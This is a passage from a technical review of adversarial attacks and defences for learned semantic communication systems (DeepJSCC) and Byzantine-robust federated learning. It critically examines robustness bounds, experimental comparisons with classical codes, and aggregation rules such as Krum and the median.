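- The network first trains normally. Starting with strong perturbations took longer and did not seem to make it more robust.
- It then continues with half the batches clean, to preserve ordinary accuracy.
- In the other half, each batch gets either SemAdv interference against a random class or interference from PGM, an older attack that damages all classes.

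On the digits, the hardened system stayed near 100% accuracy under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy remained about 5% below the no-attack level. The effect on image quality is less clear. Nan and colleagues report better image quality under attack in one set of tests, but found no further improvement from the training in a comparison with a conventional radio system.

SemMixed departs from the min-max objective by generating interference with networks trained to attack the original model, without updating them as the model becomes more robust. This saves time because a finished attack network needs no further gradients, but an attacker could train a new one against the hardened model. Success against the old interference is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than success against fresh PGD samples.

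### Training time, clean accuracy and unfamiliar attacks

Nan and colleagues needed about 3 hours to train the system normally on a single graphics card. The defence raised the total to about 10 hours, adding 3 for the SemAdv network and 4 for the adversarial training, not counting the preparation of the PGM attack. A company that trains one model centrally can manage this. It is harder when phones and cars share the training, because their smaller computers would all have to do the extra work.

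Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images because the features that help most on them can be the easiest to attack. Suppose a model can recognise cars from their outline, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, or from faint textures, which give it 99% of the time. A small perturbation can replace the textures but can't hide the outline. Ordinary training favours the textures, so the model is 99% accurate on clean images but almost always wrong under attack. With adversarial training, the model relies on the outline and is 90% accurate in both cases. A codec that reproduces whole pictures would probably lose fine detail, because the network learns to remove faint patterns and can't distinguish an attacker's from real ones.

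It is uncertain how much accuracy semantic models lose on clean images because of adversarial training. Hu and colleagues note that earlier defences did worse on clean images, but their own clean tests use versions without adversarial training. The 5% gap that Nan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is the closest thing to an estimate, but it combines the damage that the attack still does with any accuracy lost through the training.

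A more serious weakness is that the protection is specific to the attacks used in training. When Nan and colleagues trained only on PGM, SemAdv could still degrade the pictures, and PGM could still degrade them after training only on SemAdv. Hu and colleagues' over-the-air result also suggests that the protection is attack-specific.

### Mixed attacks and changes that keep the meaning

One remedy is to train on several attacks at once. SemMixed, which was trained on two attacks, did about as well against each as a model trained on that attack alone. But the designer has to know the attacks in advance, and each one adds training time.

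Another approach is to measure a perturbation by how much it changes the meaning, since two sentences can share few words and mean the same thing, or differ by one "not" and mean the opposite. In their survey of AI defences, Zhang and colleagues recommend training on paraphrases, reordered sentences and other edits that keep the meaning. They cite the conference paper by Hu and colleagues as an example, but that paper uses ordinary pixel perturbations of limited size, so it is not evidence that this approach works.

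Tahenni, Ahmed Ouameur and colleagues, in *AI Driven Semantic Protocol Attacks on 6G*, wrote the idea as an objective in 2026:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\substack{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon\\ S(x+\delta)\approx S(x)}}\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The function $S$ represents the meaning, and the attacker may use only perturbations that leave it nearly unchanged. They present this as a candidate and do not test it. $S$ is hard to choose. They suggest BLEU or embedding similarity, but BLEU would give a high score to a sentence with an added "not" and a low one to a good paraphrase. Embeddings come from a neural network, which an attacker might also fool.

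### Newer designs

The designs of Hu, Peng and Nan date from 2022 and 2023, and later work has moved beyond adversarial training alone. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Wei and others treats message length and robustness as one problem by minimising the worst-case distortion of meaning at a given transmission rate. Zhang and colleagues consider such joint designs rare. They find that most defences still assume a fixed limit on the perturbation and a single message, and that most tests of over-the-air defences use simple channel models.

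Other designs repair the damage at the receiver. SecDiff, another 2025 system that the survey covers, uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to make DeepJSCC more robust to crafted interference. The model can turn a corrupted signal back into plausible content even if the attack is unfamiliar. But it has to run for every message, which takes time and energy, and a plausible picture may not be the one the sender transmitted. *ROME* (2025) combines several models to resist semantic jamming, so an attacker has to fool more than one.

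*TwinViT-DeepJSCC* (2026) protects the transmitted code against attacks on both the image and the channel, then corrects the reconstructed image. The whole system must stay within a fixed number of channel uses, so it cannot gain robustness by sending a longer message.

### Certified bounds

A model that withstands every attack its designers tried may still fail against a new one. A certified bound would rule this out for perturbations below a given size by proving that none of them can cause more than a given amount of damage.

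Tahenni and colleagues offer such a bound for speech. Their receiver passes suspicious messages through an autoencoder $f$, a network that reconstructs its input, and limits how strongly it can magnify a change:

$$\lVert f(x+\delta)-f(x)\rVert_2\le L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 .$$

The number $L$ is the Lipschitz constant, which they set at 1.2. A perturbation of length 0.05 can then change the output by at most 0.06. To translate this into speech quality they use PESQ, a standard score on which they count 3.0 as intelligible. They start from a score of 3.2 and assume that quality falls by 1.7 points per unit of change in the output, which gives a guaranteed minimum of

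$$3.2-1.7\times1.2\times0.05=3.098.$$

The inequality is sound if $L$ is at most 1.2, but they haven't shown that it is. They argue that spectral normalisation keeps every layer from magnifying its input. The whole network's constant would then be at most 1, yet they measured 1.18. They chose 1.2 as a cautious round figure above this measurement, but a measurement on 10,000 samples can only show that $L$ is at least 1.18, since some untested input may produce a larger value. Similarly, the factor of 1.7 is the slope of a line fitted to 2,620 recordings, so it describes a typical loss of quality, and some recordings could lose more.

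The guarantee also covers a much weaker attack than the one Tahenni and colleagues simulated. It applies only when the length of the whole perturbation is at most 0.05, but the simulated attacker could change every number in the input by 0.05. For an input of 10,000 numbers, the perturbation could then have a length of 5, a hundred times the certified limit, and the formula would give a minimum quality below zero. Tahenni and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and point out that quality stayed above 3.0 in their main tests. Quality fell to 2.9 when the attacker adapted to the system's detector.

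The experiments also don't show that limiting $L$ helps. Under a combined attack, the autoencoder with limited $L$ scored 2.3 on its own, and an ordinary autoencoder scored 2.4. Adversarial training scored 2.1, compared with 1.3 for no defence and 3.2 for the full system. The attack included false facts in the knowledge base, which neither an autoencoder nor adversarial training can remove, so these scores are a poor guide to how the methods compare against perturbed inputs.

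Tahenni and colleagues name randomised smoothing as a possible source of stronger guarantees. It works with any classifier. The receiver makes many copies of an input, adds random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each, and takes the class that the model chooses most often. *Position* (2025), a paper on classifiers in general, gives the size of perturbation that cannot change this answer as

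$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big),$$

where $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate of how often the model picks the leading class, $p_2$ a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_1=0.9$ and $p_2=0.1$, the certified radius is 0.32.

An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.016, the limit Hu and colleagues used, creates a perturbation of length 0.89. Covering it with the same vote shares would require a $\sigma$ of about 0.7. Noise that strong would obscure most of a picture whose pixels run from 0 to 1, making 90% agreement much harder to reach. Using a thousand noisy copies also means running the model a thousand times for every image, which is a lot of computation for a car that has to react to a pedestrian.

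The basic smoothing formula certifies a class label, but many semantic systems output an image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that smoothing can certify the average of any bounded quantity. In principle, this could include an image-quality score such as SSIM. Even a valid certificate would cover only perturbations that an attacker adds to the input, not paraphrases or false entries in the knowledge base.

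## Built-in robustness from training on channel noise

Adversarial training takes hours of extra computation and mostly protects against attacks the designer already knows. In *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a DeepJSCC model gets some protection without adversarial training. They say that learning on a noisy channel helps the model withstand attacks on the radio signal better than a classical system does.

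Zhang and colleagues point out that the decades of theory behind classical error-correcting codes mostly concern random noise, and that hardly anyone had studied how practical codes cope with interference designed by an attacker. Most researchers still assume that classical codes withstand attacks better than neural networks do, because of that theory and because crafted perturbations easily fool neural networks.

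### From a smooth decoder to a costlier attack

During training, the channel adds random noise to every code, and the decoder still has to produce nearly the right picture. A decoder that reacted strongly to small changes in the signal would do badly, so training should favour one that reacts weakly.

The Lipschitz constant, here $\Lambda$, measures this smoothness by limiting how strongly the decoder can magnify a change in the received signal. Let $D_0$ be the distortion without an attack, meaning the squared error between the original and the output, and $D_1$ the distortion with one. An attacker who adds a perturbation of power $P$, and so of length $\sqrt P$, can lengthen the error by at most $\Lambda\sqrt P$. Therefore $\sqrt{D_1}\le\sqrt{D_0}+\Lambda\sqrt P$, which rearranges to

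$$P\;\ge\;\frac{\big(\sqrt{D_1}-\sqrt{D_0}\big)^2}{\Lambda^2}.$$

Suppose the distortion is 0.01 without an attack and the attacker wants to raise it to 0.04. The square roots are 0.1 and 0.2, so with $\Lambda=1$ the attacker needs a power of at least 0.01. Halving $\Lambda$ to 0.5 quadruples this lower bound to 0.04.

### Does noise make the decoder smooth?

The bound is sound, but it helps only if noisy training really produces a small $\Lambda$. Zhang and colleagues support this step with a formula for the distortion that channel noise causes:

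$$D_0=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_i g_i^2\Big]\;\le\;N\sigma^2\Lambda^2 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of symbols, $\sigma^2$ the noise power per symbol, and the $g_i$ are the decoder's gains, which measure how strongly it magnifies a change in each of several perpendicular directions. They conclude that a decoder with low distortion must have a small $\Lambda$. This doesn't follow, because the inequality implies only that a small $\Lambda$ keeps the noise distortion low, and a decoder with a large $\Lambda$ can have low distortion too.

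For example, take two decoders that each receive 768 symbols. One has a gain of 1 in all 768 directions, and the other has a gain of 27.7 in one direction and zero in the others. Random noise causes the same distortion in both, since 27.7 squared is about 768. But an attacker who pushes in the sensitive direction needs only 1/768 as much power to cause the same distortion in the second decoder as in the first. Noisy training penalises the sum of the squared gains. This limits the largest gain, which the attacker exploits, because its square can't exceed the sum, but the limit is much too loose to support the argument.

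The formula also leaves out the error a codec makes on a noiseless channel. A decoder that outputs the same grey square whatever it receives has $\Lambda=0$, so the formula gives zero distortion even though every picture it outputs is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues compare the two kinds of system in theory using Shannon's limits on how much information a channel can carry. An attacker can always defeat the classical system with plain noise, made strong enough that the channel can't carry the information the target quality requires. The power of that noise is therefore an upper limit on the power an attacker needs against the classical system. If the lower limit for the semantic system is higher than this, the semantic system should be more robust.

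However, Shannon's limits apply to every system with the same power and bandwidth, including the semantic one. The same plain noise would push its pictures below the target quality too, so a correct lower limit for the semantic system can't be higher than that upper limit. The theory therefore can't show that either system is better, and the claim depends on the experiments.

### The comparison under attack

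Zhang and colleagues gave the semantic and classical systems the same transmit power and channel, and tried to give them the same bandwidth. The first task was to send CIFAR-10 images using 768 symbols per image. The semantic system was a DeepJSCC network. The classical system compressed each image with BPG, a modern image format, and protected the bits with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code, a widely used type that comes close to Shannon's limit under random noise.

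The second task was channel feedback, in which a phone sends the current state of the radio channel to a base station with many antennas so that the station can aim its beam. The semantic system treated this data, a 32-by-32 table, as an image and sent it in 256 symbols.

The attacker in these tests knows the whole system and sees the received signal, including its noise, before adding a perturbation. Zhang and colleagues designed two attacks that use as little power as possible, one to break LDPC decoding and one to break the semantic decoder. They checked each attack against a second method and compared the strongest attack on each system.

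| | Images | Channel feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 12 dB | 10 dB |
| Distortion the attacker must cause | Mean squared error of 0.03 | Error energy of 2.5% of the original |
| Power needed, classical system | 0.0075 | 0.031 |
| Power needed, semantic system | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Ratio | 14 | 16 |

The powers make sense only as averages per symbol, on a scale where the signal has a power of 1, because a total of 0.0075 could hardly flip one bit, let alone defeat the code. On that scale, the attacker in the image test needed about an eighth of the channel noise power to ruin the classical picture and 1.7 times the noise power to ruin the semantic one. The semantic picture was much harder to ruin, but an attacker could still do it with 11% of the legitimate signal's power.

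These figures depend on how good the attacks are. The second attack on the classical system learned by trial and error and needed a power of 0.022 in the image test. With that attack alone, Zhang and colleagues would have found a ratio of 5 instead of 14. A better attack on the semantic decoder could also narrow the gap.

The two systems in the feedback test also don't seem to have used the same bandwidth. The classical system kept 256 values at 8 bits each, or 2,048 bits. Even with the densest modulation and the lightest error correction that Zhang and colleagues list, sending those bits would take about 614 symbols, while the semantic system used 256. The image result is easier to interpret.

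### A single quality target

Each task was tested with only one distortion target, and the ranking could change with a different one. A weak attack does some damage to a semantic system but hardly affects a classical one, because of the cliff effect. In the earlier example with $\Lambda=1$, the bound implies that an attacker needs a power of at least 0.01 to raise the distortion from 0.01 to 0.04, but only at least 0.0001 to raise it to 0.0121. A picture at the image target is badly damaged, with a typical error of 17% of the full brightness range in every pixel value. If a user needed nearly perfect pictures, an attacker might need less power against the semantic system than against the classical one.

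The two systems also fail differently. When LDPC decoding fails, the parity checks are not satisfied, so the receiver detects the error and can request the message again. A DeepJSCC decoder has no such check and outputs an image whatever it receives. For a car that has to recognise a pedestrian, a missing image may be safer than a wrong one, even if an attacker needs less power to cause the missing one.

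### Earlier evidence of fragility

The best-known evidence against built-in robustness comes from Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*. They compared a learned system that sent one of 16 messages in seven uses of the channel with a Hamming code, a simple error-correcting code, at the same rate. The two made about the same number of errors without an attack, but the learned system made more errors than the Hamming code under attack by interference with a quarter of the signal's power. In *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, by Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), an undefended system of this kind outperformed the Hamming code on a clean channel but did worse under attack.

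In both studies, however, the attacker designed the interference against a neural decoder, not the Hamming code. In the 2019 tests, the Hamming code made about as many errors under that attack as under random noise of equal power. Nan and colleagues found that their semantic system gave better pictures under attack than a classical one did with ordinary channel noise, but they never attacked the classical system. Zhang and colleagues made the fairest of these comparisons because they attacked each system with a method designed for it.

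The comparison may still be unfair to the classical system in practice, because it lets the attacker see the received signal. To break an error-correcting code with little power, an attacker has to push symbols towards the wrong bits, which requires knowing the right ones. A remote attacker who doesn't know them would push the wrong way about half the time. Neural decoders have weaknesses that don't depend on the message. Sadeghi and Larsson exploited these with interference prepared in advance, as did Nan and colleagues. The classical system could well be more robust against a remote attacker, which is the more realistic case.

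The most direct test of noisy training is in *Adversarial Attack on DL-based Massive MIMO CSI Feedback*, where Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020) trained a channel-feedback network first without noise and then with it. Noisy training worked well against random jamming, but gave only "slight resistance" to a crafted perturbation, even though the attacker used the same one for every message. Interference with a thousandth of the signal's power multiplied the error by about 8 in a model trained at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, and by about 25 in one trained at 20 dB. The increase was smaller in the model trained with more noise, as Zhang and colleagues would expect. Liu and colleagues didn't attack a classical system, so their result doesn't contradict the claim that classical codes are weaker still, but it does make noisy training look like a poor explanation for a 16-fold advantage.

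Two 2026 studies also found that learned systems fail under attack. In *SignDeepSC*, Alhaj, Tajeddine and Sarieddeen (2026) attacked a text system trained on a fading, noisy channel, and its BLEU score fell from 0.739 to 0.033. The attack was strong because it could shift each transmitted number by up to 0.7, and they didn't test a classical system either. In *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026) used a genetic algorithm to design attack signals and found that they could substantially reduce a learned link's reliability.

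### Attacks outside the bound

The bound covers average squared error, which can stay low while the meaning changes, as happened under the interference that Nan and colleagues designed. They could train this interference to make the receiver classify every CIFAR-10 picture as a dog. An attacker with such a goal may not need to damage the picture as much as Zhang and colleagues required, and may therefore need less power.

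The bound describes only the decoder, so it doesn't cover images altered before they reach the encoder, which can magnify a small change in the image into a large change in the code. A classical link offers no special protection either, since it would deliver the altered image faithfully to the classifier. *TwinViT-DeepJSCC* warns that robustness to random channel noise doesn't imply robustness to optimised perturbations. Its defences raised accuracy on altered images by up to 38 points over an undefended system, so a system without them can lose much of its accuracy to such changes.

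Smoothness doesn't help against wrong labels or poisoned updates. If malicious clients train a model to show a clear road where there is a pedestrian, the decoder can be smooth and still give the wrong picture. A malicious client can also make the decoder less smooth, because its updates change the weights that determine $\Lambda$.

### An experiment that would settle it

Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version of their network without noise or measure $\Lambda$, so their experiments can't show why the semantic system needed more attack power. To settle this, researchers would need to train the same network at several noise levels, including none, and measure the decoder's largest gain at each level. They would then attack every version, along with an LDPC system of exactly equal bandwidth, using the strongest method for each. They would also need to test a range of distortion targets,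 measure whether the meaning survived, and include a second attacker who can't see the received signal.

The explanation by Zhang and colleagues would be right if, as training noise increased, the required power rose steadily and the largest gain fell. If the semantic system kept its lead even without noisy training, something else would be the cause, perhaps its gradual loss of quality. If the lead disappeared at stricter targets or against the second attacker, the 14-fold advantage would be real but of little practical use.

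## Telling attackers from unusual honest clients

Malicious clients can train even a smooth decoder to produce the wrong picture, so the server still has to decide which updates to trust. Suppose five honest clients report changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0 for one weight. Only the fifth client has sketches, and the weight matters a lot for sketches. The average is 1.8, but the median is 1.0. The median would still be 1.0 if the fifth client had reported 1.2 or 500, so a server that uses the median learns nothing about sketches.

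The earlier argument for a lower limit on the robustness coefficient κ shows that other robust rules have the same problem. If the first four clients had all sent 1.0, any rule with a finite κ would have to return 1.0 in case the fifth was an attacker. If the fifth is honest, the correct answer is 1.8, and the squared error is a quarter of the variance. Ruan and colleagues cite a general result that any rule able to withstand $f$ attackers among $n$ clients has a squared error of at least $f/(n-f)$ times the variance on some inputs, even when nobody attacks.

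Karimireddy and colleagues measured this effect with 20 honest clients and a set of handwritten digits in which each digit was rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. Models trained with these three robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. (The test images must have been just as uneven, because a model that knows three of ten equally common digits can't score much above 30%.) Centred clipping, which gives every client some influence, matched plain averaging.

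Attackers can exploit differences between honest clients without sending anything false. Karimireddy and colleagues designed the mimic attack, in which every attacker copies the update of one honest client so that the aggregation rule gives that client's data too much weight. With 5 attackers among 25 clients and very different data on each client, accuracy fell to 64% with the median and 37% with Krum, but was 93% with plain averaging. When the clients had similar data, accuracy stayed above 90% with every rule. A server could reject exact copies, but attackers could get round that by adding a little noise.

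### Two numbers for how much clients differ

To work out how much harm this can do, theorists need a measure of how much honest clients differ. The usual one is $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity. If $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest clients, $\nabla L_i$ the gradient of client $i$ and $\nabla L_{\mathcal H}$ the honest average, it requires that for every setting $\theta$ of the weights

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert\nabla L_i(\theta)-\nabla L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathcal H}(\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

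The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. $G$ covers the disagreement that remains when the average gradient is zero, which happens when the shared model is as good as it can be for the honest clients on average. At that point, the gradients from clients with sketches may still point in a different direction from those of clients with photos. $B$ allows for more disagreement while the model is far from that point and the gradients are large.

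In the five-client example, the variance is 2.56 and the squared average is 3.24. The inequality holds there with $G=0$ and $B^2=0.8$, or with $B=0$ and $G^2=2.6$, but a valid pair $(G, B)$ has to satisfy it for every setting of the weights.

Earlier theory used $G$ alone. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues show that this fails even for least-squares regression, which fits a straight line to data. In their example, there is a single weight $\theta$ and two clients with one data point each. One client's loss is $\theta^2/2$, so its gradient is $\theta$. The other client's input is zero, so the weight doesn't affect its loss and its gradient is always zero. The average gradient is $\theta/2$ and the variance is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ increases, so no fixed $G$ is large enough. But the variance always equals the squared average, so $G=0$ and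 $B=1$ describe the two clients exactly.

For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that $B^2=2L_{\max}/\mu-1$ is always large enough. Here $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss and $\mu$ is, roughly, the smallest curvature of the average loss. The formula always gives at least 1, and it gives 19 when $L_{\max}/\mu$ is 10. This can be more than necessary. For the two clients above, it gives 3, although 1 is enough.

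### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the fraction of attackers at which no method can guarantee a useful model. Theorists had put it at one half. Allouah and colleagues proved that it is lower when clients differ, and that a guarantee is possible only if

$$\frac fn<\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

Below this point, some error is still unavoidable. In the worst case, the squared gradient of the final model, which would be zero at the honest optimum, is at least

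$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

The proof constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose four of 20 clients are attackers. Four clients report that some weight should be 0, four others report that it should be $z$, and the remaining 12 have data for which the weight hardly matters. The server can't tell which group of four is lying. The best value is 0 if the second group is lying and close to $z$ if the first group is, so whatever value the server chooses will be wrong by about $z/2$ or more in one of the two cases.

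$B$ limits how little the 12 clients' losses can depend on the weight. If their losses don't depend on it at all, their gradients are zero. Let $g$ be the gradient of each of the other four honest clients. The average over the 16 honest clients is then $g/4$, and the variance is $3g^2/16$, three times the squared average. The definition permits this once $B^2$ reaches 3, the value at which $1/(2+B^2)$ equals 4/20. The distance $z$ can then be arbitrarily large. With a smaller $B$, the 12 clients' losses must depend on the weight to some extent, and this dependence together with $G$ limits $z$.

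An honest majority isn't enough to protect a semantic model. Sixteen of the 20 clients are honest, but only four of those have data relevant to the weight, and four attackers can match them. Attackers who pretend to have sketches only have to outnumber the honest clients that really have them.

The table shows the limits for 20 clients. The error factor is $f/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, which multiplies $G^2/4$ in the bound.

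| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Most attackers allowed | Error factor, 1 attacker | Error factor, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.06 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 6 | 0.06 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 3 | 0.07 | No guarantee |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1 | 0.10 | No guarantee |

With four attackers, raising $B^2$ from 0 to 2 triples the unavoidable error. A fifth attacker at $B^2=2$ makes the denominator zero, so no guarantee remains. With a single attacker, $B$ hardly matters until it is large, so keeping attackers out may help more than a better aggregation rule. For the cluster of ten vehicles discussed earlier, Krum's formal requirement allows three attackers, but at $B^2=2$ no rule can guarantee anything against more than two.

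Allouah and colleagues also looked for the breakdown point experimentally. Ten honest clients held one digit each, and between one and nine attackers sent reversed gradients. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by Krum, the trimmed mean or one of the two medians. All four combinations failed once attackers exceeded a quarter of the clients. A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to $B^2=2$, but these rules may fail before the theoretical limit, so the experiment doesn't establish that value.

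The limit applies only to a server that has no information besides the updates, so it doesn't cover the tests on trusted data described earlier.

### What the usual rules can guarantee

The breakdown point describes the best conceivable method. For a rule with robustness coefficient κ, Allouah and colleagues proved that after many rounds the average squared gradient is at most

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2},$$

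provided that $\kappa B^2<1$. If κ had its lowest possible value, $f/(n-2f)$, this would become $fG^2/(n-(2+B^2)f)$, which matches the lower bound except for the factor of 4. But Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that attains this κ, so for the usual rules the two bounds were still some way apart.

Later papers have narrowed the gap. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proves for $B=0$ that an error of order $\kappa G^2$ is unavoidable, and gives methods that reach this level in close to the fewest possible gradient computations. In 2026, Ruan and colleagues extended the lower bound to any $B$ and found that it is of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, the same as the upper bound.

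Their proof uses an artificial rule that makes the largest error κ allows in every round, always pulling the model away from the optimum. Nobody can therefore prove a better bound from κ alone. A real rule such as the trimmed mean could still do better than its κ suggests, since its errors need not all point the same way.

The next table applies the formula to 100 clients with 10 attackers, using the coefficients given earlier.

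| Rule | κ | Guarantee requires $B^2$ below | Error bound at $B^2=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.56 | 0.15 | 19.1 $G^2$ |
| Either median | 5.06 | 0.20 | 10.3 $G^2$ |
| Multi-Krum | 2.62 | 0.38 | 3.6 $G^2$ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.92 $G^2$ |
| Lowest possible κ | 0.125 | 8 | 0.13 $G^2$ |

These guarantees are weak. The general formula for convex losses always gives $B^2 \geq 1$, so without a better estimate of $B$, only the trimmed mean might qualify. The rules may well work outside these limits, because most of the coefficients are upper bounds. But an operator who chooses Krum or a median for clients with very different data is relying on experiments rather than theory.

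Heterogeneity can also slow training. The convergence rate in the upper bound contains the factor $1-\kappa B^2$, so at $\kappa B^2=0.5$ training could take about twice as many rounds and uploads. Allouah and colleagues saw a slowdown in their experiments but don't know whether it is unavoidable.

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) studies servers that must also hide whether any particular client took part. Its lower bound is of order $fG^2/(n-f)$ without this privacy requirement. The requirement adds a term that grows in proportion to the number of weights and shrinks with the square of the number of honest clients, so it is largest when a small group trains a large encoder.

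### What momentum can and cannot remove

Momentum, as explained earlier, averages out the noise from small random batches but not the differences between clients' data. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of this noise, Ruan and colleagues find that the error left after long training is of order

$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

without momentum and $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ with it. If $\sigma^2=9$ and $G^2=1$, momentum removes nine tenths of the error. If the values are the other way round, it removes one tenth.

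Their experiments with 17 clients agree with the formula. When clients had very different digits but used large batches, momentum made almost no difference, and the robust rules did worse than plain averaging even without an attacker. When clients had similar data and computed each gradient from a single image, momentum brought the rules from much worse than plain averaging to about as good. With different data, single-image batches and four attackers, momentum helped but did not fully close the gap. A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

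### Bucketing and mixing

Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing average some of the updates before the server applies a robust rule. They can bring a rule closer to the theoretical limit but not past it, and a lone unusual client stays an outlier under both methods. In the five-client example, bucketing in pairs gives three buckets, only one of which contains the fifth client. The median of the three is between 1.0 and 1.1, depending on the shuffle. Mixing with an allowance for one attacker turns the first four updates into 1.0 and the fifth into 2.03, so the median is 1.0.

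Bucketing helps more when several clients share the unusual data, as was probably the case in Karimireddy and colleagues' test with unevenly distributed digits. Buckets of two raised the median's accuracy from 80% to 96% and the geometric median's from 83% to 97%. Under the mimic attack, the median's accuracy rose from 64% to 79% and Krum's from 37% to 53%, which is still far below that of the plain average.

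Both methods assume that attackers are few. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested them on digits with 20 clients in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*. Rules with bucketing failed once there were more than four attackers, although the same rules without bucketing withstood at least six. Mixing helped when clients' data differed moderately, but it failed when more than 80% of the data was sorted by digit and 30% of the clients were attackers, because an honest client's nearest neighbours then included too many attackers.

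### Models that can fit everyone

The lower bound on the error disappears if $G=0$. This happens when one model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, because all their gradients are then zero at the same point. As training approaches that point, honest updates become more alike, and any attacker who keeps interfering stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can then reach the exact optimum despite the attackers, and they argue that large neural networks usually have enough weights to fit all the honest clients' data.

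The proof still requires a small $B$, with $B^2<1/(60c\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the fraction of attackers and $c$ is a constant that depends on the rule. With $c=1$ and 10% attackers, $B^2$ must be below 0.17.

An image codec is also unlikely to have $G=0$, however many weights it has. A DeepJSCC encoder compresses 3,072 pixel values into a few hundred noisy symbols, so some error always remains. A code that uses more of its symbols for the fine lines in sketches has fewer left for the colours in photos, so the best compromise differs between clients with different images. A system that sends only the class of an image comes closer to $G=0$, since its training error can fall almost to zero.

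### A shared encoder with a local part for each client

Clients may not need to agree on the whole model. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, let them share an encoder but gave each its own last layer, called a head. They assume that the data of client $i$ follow

$$y=h_i\,\varphi_w(x)+\text{noise},$$

where $\varphi_w$ is the shared encoder with weights $w$ and $h_i$ is the client's own linear head. In each round:

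1. The server sends out the encoder.
2. Each client fits its head to one batch of its data.
3. The client uses a separate batch to compute a gradient for the encoder, adds it to its momentum and sends the result.
4. The server combines these updates with a robust rule. The heads never leave the clients.

Suppose the encoder measures some feature of an image, and four clients need to multiply it by 1 while the fifth needs to multiply it by 5. If they shared the multiplier, their updates to it would keep conflicting. With local heads, each client learns its own multiplier, and none needs to change the encoder. The honest clients' updates therefore become similar, which makes an attacker easier to spot.

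Toso and colleagues proved that the permanent error caused by heterogeneity then disappears. Their theorem assumes that one encoder suits every honest client, that training starts close to this encoder, that clients fit their heads exactly, and that κ is below a threshold. They report that *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, another 2026 paper, requires enough samples instead of limiting κ, but only covers regression with a single shared model.

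The number of samples needed is a serious obstacle for large encoders. The bound contains the term $\kappa\sigma^2 d/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is here the noise in the labels, $N$ is the number of samples per client and $d$ is at least the number of weights in the encoder. For the layer of 8.4 million weights described earlier and 1,000 samples per client, $d/N$ is 8,400. The error vanishes only if each client has far more samples than the encoder has weights, which is unlikely for a phone or car. The theorem therefore supports the general idea, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work in a large semantic model.

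In experiments with 50 honest clients and 5 attackers per round, local heads raised accuracy by 38 to 42 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19 to 22 points on FEMNIST, compared with a single shared model under the same robust rules. The CIFAR-10 gain probably overstates the benefit. Each client had only two of the ten classes, so if it was tested on those two, its head had a much easier task than the shared model. Guessing between two classes gives 50%, more than the 46% that the shared model reached with Krum under the mimic attack. FEMNIST is a fairer test because its clients are different people writing the same set of characters.

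Toso and colleagues didn't test their method on semantic communication, where a receiver has to decode other clients' messages. The method adapts each client's head to that client's own data, so a car that trained its decoder on daytime streets might do badly with a picture from a car that drives at night. A local head makes more sense when receivers use the same code for different tasks, for instance when one car looks for pedestrians and another reads road signs. The private last layer could also be in the sender's encoder, as in the two-transmitter system of Sagduyu and colleagues, but then the receiver must be able to decode each sender's version.

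### Rules that ignore distant updates

Wang and colleagues keep a single shared model and change the rule instead. Their rule minimises a loss, but this loss is a penalty on the distance between each update and the result, and has nothing to do with the model's training error. For an update at distance $x$, the penalty is

$$\phi(x)=\begin{cases}x^2/2 & \text{if } x\le\tau,\\ \tau^2/2 & \text{if } x>\tau.\end{cases}$$

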